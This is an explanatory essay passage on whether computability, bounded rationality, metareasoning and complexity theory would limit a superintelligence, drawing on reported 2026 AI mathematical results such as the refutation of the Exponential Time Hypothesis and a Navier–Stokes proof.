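Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, sets a similar limit on proof. In any consistent formal system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved. A version of this follows from Turing's result. If such a system proved only true statements and could settle every claim of the form "program P halts on this input", a computer could go through all possible proofs until it found one that settled the claim. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

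The second premise is therefore false as stated. No computer program can answer every well-defined question, however fast its hardware.

The theorems rule out a single program that answers every case correctly, but an AI may still be able to settle a particular case that interests people. It can find out whether a program halts within a billion steps by running it for up to a billion steps. It can also study programs' code to prove that many of them halt, and admit that it doesn't know about the rest.

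The theorems also don't limit AI to roughly human ability, since people can't solve the halting problem either. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds escape such limits, and that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a computer. Hutter replies that their argument treats minds as infallible deductive machines, which neither people nor AIs are. People who make mistakes can't use the theorem to prove that they are more than machines.

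### Rationality for finite minds

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wanted a theory of rational choice for creatures with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Hertwig and Kozyreva describe how he criticised the "Olympian" ideal of rationality, which he thought belonged in Platonic heaven. He pointed out that perfect play in chess would require examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed that people often satisfice, meaning that they consider options until they find one that is good enough. For example, a flat-hunter satisfices by taking the first flat that is under a certain rent and within half an hour of work.

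Simon's account describes a lot of real behaviour, but it doesn't tell a designer what the best possible limited reasoner would be like. I. J. Good, who had earlier described the intelligence explosion, gave a more demanding standard in 1971. What he called type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". (Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.)

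Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare this standard with three others:

| Standard | What the agent does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the best action at every instant, given its information | Choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually finds what would have been the best action when it began to think | A chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
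| Metalevel rationality (Good's type II) | Chooses the best combination of thinking and acting | Choosing what to think about also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment | Somebody still has to find that program |

Bounded optimality avoids impossible demands because it is a standard for whole programs instead of single decisions. A designer looks for the program with the highest expected utility among those that a particular machine can run, given the environments it will face. Russell and Subramanian found provably optimal designs for simple cases and illustrated them with an automated mail-sorting facility, where a machine has only a short time to read each address.

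A bounded-optimal program may still make mistakes that more computation would have prevented. If it spent longer on each letter, it would miss too many others. By this standard, a superintelligence could be the best possible program for its hardware and still often be wrong. With better hardware, the best possible program would perform better.

### When to stop thinking

Taking time to think has drawbacks even when electricity is free. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone planning its route. While it thinks, it must either spend energy hovering or deal with having fallen.

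The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to bring to the agent's decision, minus its cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes this definition from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991. In symbols, for a computation c and an agent with beliefs b:

VOC(c, b) = E(value of the best action after c) − (value of the best action given b) − cost(c)

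E is the average over the possible results of c. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

To apply the rule, an agent needs to know how quickly extra thought improves its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rough formula from Snell and colleagues (2024), in which a language model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. Doubling the tokens therefore adds about the same number of percentage points each time.

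Suppose a factory's production line has stopped and an AI has to find the fault. A correct diagnosis is worth $1,000, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each minute of delay costs $10. After one minute of thought the AI has a 30% chance of being right, and every doubling of its thinking time adds ten percentage points.

| Total thinking time | Chance of being right | Gain from this doubling | Cost of the extra delay | Net value |
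|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40% | $100 | $10 | +$90 |
| 4 minutes | 50% | $100 | $20 | +$80 |
| 8 minutes | 60% | $100 | $40 | +$60 |
| 16 minutes | 70% | $100 | $80 | +$20 |
| 32 minutes | 80% | $100 | $160 | −$60 |

If the AI can stop only at these times, it should stop after 16 minutes, although it has a 30% chance of being wrong. If its hardware were four times faster, it could do in 16 minutes what used to take 64, which would raise its chance of being right to 90%. Doubling the time again would still cost $160 and gain at most $100, so it should still stop after 16 minutes. Extra speed would shorten the wait only when accuracy got close to 100%. A very fast AI could therefore have good reasons not to answer instantly.

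The gains from longer reasoning eventually stop. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small open models on 60 problems from the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2% right with 500 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Models that continue reasoning after reaching a correct answer can abandon it.

How a system uses its tokens also matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one chain of thought, comparing several complete attempts, and searching through partial solutions. These methods fail in different ways, so a peak at 12,000 tokens for one chain of thought is weak evidence of what a larger system could gain from more computation.

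Researchers have begun to train models to stop reasoning at the right time. The method in *Settle* (2026) teaches a model to finish once its answer has stopped changing. The trained model scored about seven percentage points higher than the original model with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and used 6.8% fewer tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a rule for giving up early on questions that the model probably can't solve. The stopping rule in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) is the closest to the theory because it maximises correctness minus a penalty for every token. All of these methods are approximations, and Lin concluded that perfect control over one's own thinking is impractical in general.

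### What a limited observer can learn

Computation also affects how much a machine can learn from its data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without human examples. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short, so by classical measures of information AlphaZero's large neural network contains hardly any information beyond them, though it has plainly learned a lot.

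The classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such a logically omniscient observer would know a game's best strategy as soon as it knew the rules, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. An observer with limited computing power has to compute the strategy.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for finite observers, which they call epiplexity. Suppose an observer can run only programs that finish within a time T. Among those programs, it looks for the model P that makes the following total as small as possible:

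length of P + average length of the data when encoded with P

The length of the best model is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer. A model that memorises everything is too long, and one that ignores every pattern leaves too much data to encode.

How much structure an observer can find in data depends on its computing power. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible secret until one matched the digits it had seen, then predict the rest. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, an observer with limited computing power can't distinguish the string from random digits, even if it collects more of the output.

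Limited computation can also lead an observer to learn concepts that an unlimited observer doesn't need. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. An unlimited observer can calculate every cell, but a limited observer makes better predictions if it learns to recognise gliders and how they move, even though gliders are not part of the rules.

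With more computation, a superintelligence could find patterns in old measurements that look like noise to people, and it could generate useful training data by simulation or self-play. It still couldn't extract every pattern. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task.

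### The price of a hard answer

In September 2026, OpenAI used a large amount of computation to solve a single famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

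The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once. They finished some 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. One model writing 80 tokens a second would need more than 50 years to produce that much text. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computation cost several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that company executives also put the cost in the millions.

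Quanta Magazine reports that the agents' proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's staff also steered the search. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

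The proof is evidence against both the strong claim and the early-limit claim. A system that knew every consequence of its premises would not have needed 88 hours or 130 billion tokens. But four days is very little time for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and a few million dollars is a modest sum for a large company.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task drops at least fourfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5 and more efficient algorithms a factor of about 3. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Customer prices for a given level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because of competition between AI companies.

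These estimates assume that recent trends continue and apply to work that AI can already do. Harder tasks may need larger models that use much more computation. In a contest such as cyber-defence, cheaper computation may lead both sides to use more of it.

A fourfold fall in cost each year affects some limits far more than others. It doesn't make the halting problem solvable. For AIXItl, every extra bit of program length doubles the work, so the same budget would cover programs only two bits longer each year. But if the Navier–Stokes computation cost $4 million in 2026, it would cost about $1,000 in 2032.

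## Problems that are hard for any computer

More computing power makes some problems much more manageable and others only slightly more so. Complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, explains the difference by studying how much more time and memory a problem needs as it gets bigger. Its theorems apply to every program an ordinary computer could run, whether a person or an AI writes it.

### How costs grow

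Suppose one program takes n³ steps to solve a problem with n parts, and another takes 2ⁿ. Doubling n multiplies the first program's work by eight, while the second program's work doubles with each added part. Growth that stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, is called polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. The table shows how long each program would run on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

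| Size, n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could use the n³ program on problems ten times as large in the same time. With the 2ⁿ program, it could add only ten to n.

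Complexity theorists count a program as quick if its running time grows polynomially with the size of its input, n. This is a rough convention, since a program that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless even for n = 3. It works fairly well because the polynomial programs people find usually have small exponents.

### Finding an answer and checking one

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. Suppose a host must decide which of n people to invite to dinner. Friends send conditions such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl", and the host wants a guest list that meets all of them. Each person is a variable with two settings, in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible lists. If no condition mentions more than three people, the problem is 3-SAT. The host can easily check a proposed list by going through the conditions one by one, but finding a list that works may be very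 hard.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. Complexity theorists usually turn the problem into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any round trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Showing such a route proves that the answer is yes, and adding up its length takes moments.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence, such as a guest list or a route. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need the evidence. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose yes-answers it can quickly check.

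In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a satisfiability problem. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for everything in NP. A problem with this property is called NP-hard, or NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes. An employee of Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. This problem, satisfiability, the travelling salesman and tens of thousands of others are equivalent, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

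NP-hardness describes the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size, and many inputs are far easier. *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard* reports that Glucose, a SAT-solving program, took 25 seconds to solve a car-production scheduling problem with 48,491 variables. Glucose had still not solved a different problem, with only 1,019 variables, after a night of computing. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular problem will take.

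### Planning and PSPACE

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects. For example, a warehouse robot can lift a box only if nothing is on top of it. The planner must work out whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal.

Planning can be harder than anything in NP because the plan may be too long to check. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving 64 discs takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move a second. But the player needs very little memory, since only the current positions of the discs matter.

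PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a computer can try candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that planning, in a simple standard language for describing actions, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. If the planner considers only plans of polynomial length, the problem is in NP, because someone can check such a plan step by step.

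### What mathematicians have proved

P lies inside NP, NP lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXP, the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ. The proof resembles Turing's argument about the halting problem. It constructs a program that simulates every fast program and then gives the opposite answer. At least one of the three steps from P to EXP must therefore add new problems, but nobody has proved which.

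| Class | What a computer needs | Among its hardest problems | Does it differ from P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Polynomial time to check a yes-answer | Satisfiability, travelling salesman | Most experts think so, without proof |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Planning | Most experts think so, without proof |
| EXP | Exponential time | Chess on an n × n board | Yes (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) |

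Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result about chess in 1981, and it doesn't depend on any conjecture. As the board grows, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially, provided that no rule cuts games short. The result doesn't establish how hard perfect play is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because complexity theory describes how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, and that board's size is fixed.

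### Brute force with the power of the Sun

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to try every possibility. Suppose a computer searches for a working guest list by testing every possible list, and erases only one bit per test. At room temperature, Landauer's bound on the heat from erasing a bit means that each test uses at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A real search would use far more, since real chips use thousands of times more energy per bit and a real test would erase many bits.

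A one-gigawatt plant produces about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules in a year. That is enough energy for 1.1 × 10³⁷ tests, or about 2¹²³, so the computer could handle 123 people. The Sun produces about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year, enough for about 2¹⁸¹ tests. With 380 quadrillion times as much power as the plant supplies, the computer could handle only 58 more yes-or-no variables.

Reversible computing, which avoids most erasure, could perform more steps with the same energy, but every extra variable would still double the number of steps needed. If Lloyd's ultimate laptop could test one list with each operation, it would test about 2¹⁹³ in a year. These figures apply only to brute force, which Glucose can't have used to solve its 48,491-variable problem. It must have used regularities in the problem to rule out huge numbers of settings at once.

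### Approximate answers and the Unique Games Conjecture

AI changed complexity theory within about two months in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including solutions to some of the field's best-known open problems. One result added to the list of problems that no program can solve in general by showing that this is true of determining whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers or fractions. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers to some problems.

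When an exact answer would take too long to compute, people often accept one that is nearly as good. For example, a school might want to divide its pupils into two classes in a way that separates as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard. Dividing the pupils at random separates half of the pairs on average, and a polynomial-time method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. For years nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee 90%.

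The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns a puzzle in which a player gives each point in a network one of several colours. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour the other must have. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy. The player picks a colour for one point, follows the rules from there, and tries another colour if they clash. This method fails if even a few rules must be broken, because the player doesn't know which rules to follow. Khot conjectured that with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can.

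Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture has implications for a range of optimisation problems. If it is true, finding even slightly better approximations than those given by semidefinite programming, a standard technique, is NP-hard. For the school, this means that guaranteeing anything above about 87.8% is NP-hard. Before October, mathematicians had proved this only for guarantees above 94.1%. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI had also proved the main consequences without relying on the conjecture.

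The theorem doesn't make all approximation hard. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, computer scientists have long had polynomial-time methods that guarantee a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest, such as 1%. The theorem also concerns only guarantees that hold for every input, so a method might find an excellent division for every real school and still fail on an artificial one.

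### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Later in October, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that most complexity theorists had relied on. Trying all the settings of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, but Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that an algorithm from 1985 solves 3-SAT in about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2⁰·⁶⁹ⁿ. Later algorithms reduced the 0.69 further. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH, which said that such progress must stop somewhere above zero. More exactly, it said that for some positive number c, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

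Models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model used 14 million output tokens, which one model writing 80 tokens a second could produce in two days. The work on the Navier–Stokes problem had taken about 9,000 times as many. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting all the settings that meet the conditions.

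Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2ᴱ, where

E = C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

and C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), so E becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. Whatever positive value someone proposes for c, E eventually falls below cn, which is why the hypothesis is false.

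"Eventually" is a very long way off. The table shows E if C is 1 and the logarithms have base 2.

| Number of variables, n | Exponent, E |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00n |
| 1 million | 0.97n |
| 1 billion | 0.90n |
| 10²⁶ | 0.69n |

At a million variables, the formula still gives about 2⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. It gives more steps than the 1985 algorithm until n is close to 10²⁶.

The real algorithm does even worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the choices in OpenAI's paper to work out when the algorithm stops trying every setting and begins to save time. The version that achieves the formula above tries every setting for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer's memory could hold such an input. The discovery therefore doesn't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem, though a later algorithm based on the same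 ideas might.

The refutation matters more for theory. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Many of them used that assumption to argue that a known algorithm was close to the best possible. For example, you can look for k mutual friends by checking every group of k people, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better as k grows. That argument no longer works. Its conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but it now needs another proof.

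The new algorithm also doesn't improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Those methods take roughly 2ⁿ and 2ⁿᐟ² steps, respectively. A computer can translate either problem into 3-SAT, but Computational Complexity explains that the translation creates too many variables. One natural translation of the travelling salesman problem has a variable for every pairing of a city with a position in the route. A hundred cities then need at least 10,000 variables, and solving a 3-SAT problem of that size takes far more than the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps the existing method needs.

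A 3-SAT algorithm would speed up everything in NP to less than exponential time only if its exponent grew more slowly than every fixed positive power of n, including √n and the cube root of n. Fortnow writes that OpenAI's result isn't close to this.

### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A set of n qubits can be in a combination of all 2ⁿ settings, but reading them yields only one setting, at random. Popular accounts are therefore misleading when they say, as they often do, that the machine tries every answer at once. A useful quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel out so that a right one is likely to appear, and this requires the problem to have suitable structure.

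Quantum computers can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. They therefore can't solve the halting problem either. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) makes this point against writers who expect quantum technology to set off an intelligence explosion. The paper also concludes that quantum technology cannot contribute to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since ordinary chips have the same limit and have contributed a great deal to AI.

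The most famous quantum speed-up is for factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do this in polynomial time, whereas every published method for ordinary computers takes much longer. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Quantum computers should also be very good at simulating molecules and materials, which obey quantum mechanics. Factoring is in NP, but most experts think it isn't NP-hard, so Shor's algorithm doesn't provide a fast way to solve satisfiability or the travelling salesman problem.

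Quantum computers offer a smaller gain for brute-force search. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches N candidates in about √N steps, and other researchers have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only test candidates. A quantum computer that took a trillion steps a second for a year could search about 2¹³⁰ candidates, compared with 2⁶⁵ for an ordinary computer at the same speed. That doubles the number of yes-or-no variables the search can handle, but each further variable still multiplies the time by about 1.4. The steps also have to run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers sharing a search finish only ten times sooner than one.

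AI settled another question about quantum speed-ups in the autumn of 2026. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed in 2009. It applies to yes-or-no questions about a very long string of bits that an algorithm can look up individually. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why an ordinary computer can nearly keep up with a quantum one on most such strings:

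1. If a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, a polynomial of degree at most 2T gives the probability that it answers yes. (A team of researchers showed this in 1998.)
2. According to the new theorem, as long as this probability still varies a good deal from string to string, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. For a polynomial of degree d, the influence is at least about 1/d⁶.
3. An ordinary computer looks up that bit, finds the next influential one, and continues until the remaining bits hardly matter. It then knows how the quantum algorithm would probably answer.

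The ordinary computer needs more look-ups than the quantum one, but only polynomially more. This comparison leaves out the work of choosing which bits to look up.

According to Aaronson, the theorem rules out only a kind of quantum speed-up that he and most of his colleagues already thought impossible. He says one computer scientist misread it when he announced on social media that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, which uses a repeating pattern that random strings don't have, and simulations of physics and chemistry generally don't depend on looking up bits. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum speed-up even with random data, for problems that require finding a solution rather than answering yes or no.

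### Proofs that no faster method exists

A mathematician can show that a problem is easy by finding one fast algorithm, but to show that it is hard, she has to prove that every fast algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. Such proofs are rare, but in November 2026 AI produced two that mathematicians had sought for decades.

One of these problems concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant from linear algebra. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different suitable job.

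A computer can work out an n × n determinant with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent. The conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP, after two classes of algebraic problems that resemble P and NP. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released a proof.

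Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the size of the bounds. Anthropic's is the stronger one. Up to a constant in the exponent, the number of operations must be at least

n to the power (log n)¹ᐟ³

The exponent keeps growing with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent grows slowly. For a table with a million rows, if the constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the bound is only about n^2.4, while the best known methods would take about 2^1,000,000 operations. The theorem doesn't establish where the true number of operations lies between these two figures.

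The day after those proofs, OpenAI settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) grows with n. This operation takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and mathematicians spent more than half a century lowering the exponent further. Many of them expected it to reach 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's October release had lowered it to 9/4 and that the new paper proved it can go no lower. Easy problems can therefore have exact limits too, although this limit describes how the number of steps grows as matrices grow without bound, and doesn't determine how fast a particular chip can multiply matrices of the sizes used today.

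### Whether P equals NP

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%. He lowered it to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which showed that 3-SAT was easier than experts had believed. He raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

Aaronson and Fortnow agree that P probably doesn't equal NP, but they disagree on when a proof will come. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". A week later, Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He argues that mathematicians understand computation too poorly to rule out every efficient algorithm. They can't explain why neural networks are so powerful, and a proof would have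 to show that no efficient neural network, with any setting of its weights, can solve an NP-complete problem.

A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days, so Fortnow would need to be confident that humans could not find a proof in centuries either. Recent events support this caution. Aaronson had not expected a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, and AI found one. But VP ≠ VNP and the matrix result both concern methods built from arithmetic operations. General programs can also examine the individual digits of their data and use them in any way, which makes it harder to rule out all such programs.

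A proof that P = NP would mean that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, but it might not give a usable one. According to the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), such a proof would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that encryption is safe. Encryption relies on particular problems, such as factoring, which could turn out to be easy even if the NP-complete ones are hard. It also needs problems that are hard for nearly every key, whereas P ≠ NP guarantees only that some inputs are hard. On 27 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking that would not immediately endanger any system in use. In early December,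 *Math*, AIAIAI.FYI's feed of news headlines, listed an announcement by Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Fortnow separates the formal question from the practical one in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). The formal question is whether one algorithm solves every input of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The practical question is whether computers can solve the inputs people care about. He thinks AI and other advances in computing have already delivered most of the benefits people once hoped to get from P = NP, even though P and NP are probably different.

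## Whether hard problems would keep an AI weak

Planning, scheduling and many other useful tasks are intractable in general. The main argument from complexity theory for the early-limit claim is that even a superintelligence could therefore do them only slightly better than humans can.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a version of this argument from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. He reasoned that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who work on the hardest ones "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. That reassurance is less convincing today. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the experience of Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of approximation.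 On 11 September he began to receive text messages about a rumour that OpenAI had proved the conjecture. The senders suggested that he publish any results of his own now.

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped to start Facebook's AI research lab, gives a later version in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas results about hardness apply to every solver, however clever. He overlooks the Legg–Hutter measure, about which Leike and Hutter proved theorems, though discouraging ones. Adams expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. He also thinks that anyone who wants extreme measures against AI, such as banning whole branches of research, should first offer an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

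### The argument in five premises

The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps that such arguments usually leave out:

1. Most useful tasks are NP-hard or harder. Examples include planning routes, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
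4. Slightly larger solutions bring only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small effects in the long run.

The argument's conclusion is that an AI that became the best agent would change little. Gwern adds that the argument depends on many such AIs having only a small effect together. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks they are questionable or false.

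The argument is strongest for tasks that require searching through possibilities. Suppose an AI has a million times as much computing power as its rivals. If both sides test every combination of yes-or-no choices, the AI can handle only 20 more choices. If both examine every line of play in chess, with about 35 legal moves in each position, the AI can look only about four moves further ahead. A better algorithm would help, but there may not be one.

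A Reddit commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, agreed in a discussion with Gwern that the usual objections to complexity barriers are valid and well known. But the commenter argued that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. An AI therefore can't assume that every barrier is an artefact of the theory.

### Hard in general, easy in practice

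Useful tasks are often far easier than the worst case, because they contain regularities that a program can exploit. Gwern quotes results from a planning program that translates each task into a satisfiability problem. One satellite-scheduling task from a standard test set became a problem with 19.9 million variables and 70 million conditions. Not counting the translation, the program solved it in 14.5 seconds and never undid a choice.

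Approximate answers can also come very close to the best one. By 2007, researchers had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. The number of possible round trips has more than 11 million digits, and nobody knew which was the shortest. The researchers could still bound the error because a separate calculation had proved a minimum length for any route.

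Specialised methods can avoid a limit that applies to general ones. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But a clerk sorting a million exam papers by mark can put each paper on one of 101 piles, for marks from 0 to 100, and finish after a million placements without comparing any papers.

Engineers can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human at finding its way around, but if its owners put barcodes on the floor, it can always work out its location by scanning them.

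These replies refute the claim that NP-hard tasks are manageable only at small sizes. They don't show that a superintelligence would have a large advantage, because people can use the same methods, and a good approximation leaves less room for improvement. For example, no future AI could shorten the route through 1.9 million cities by more than 0.0474%.

### How small advantages grow

Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty as problems get larger and still differ greatly in what they can do. Complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as how well the code is tuned and how fast the hardware is. Gwern notes that careful tuning and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. A rich company, or an AI that controls a lot of hardware, can also use more computers. With brute-force search, extra computing power handles only slightly larger problems,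 but with many other methods it handles much larger ones. For example, if a method takes n² steps, a million times more computing power handles problems a thousand times as large.

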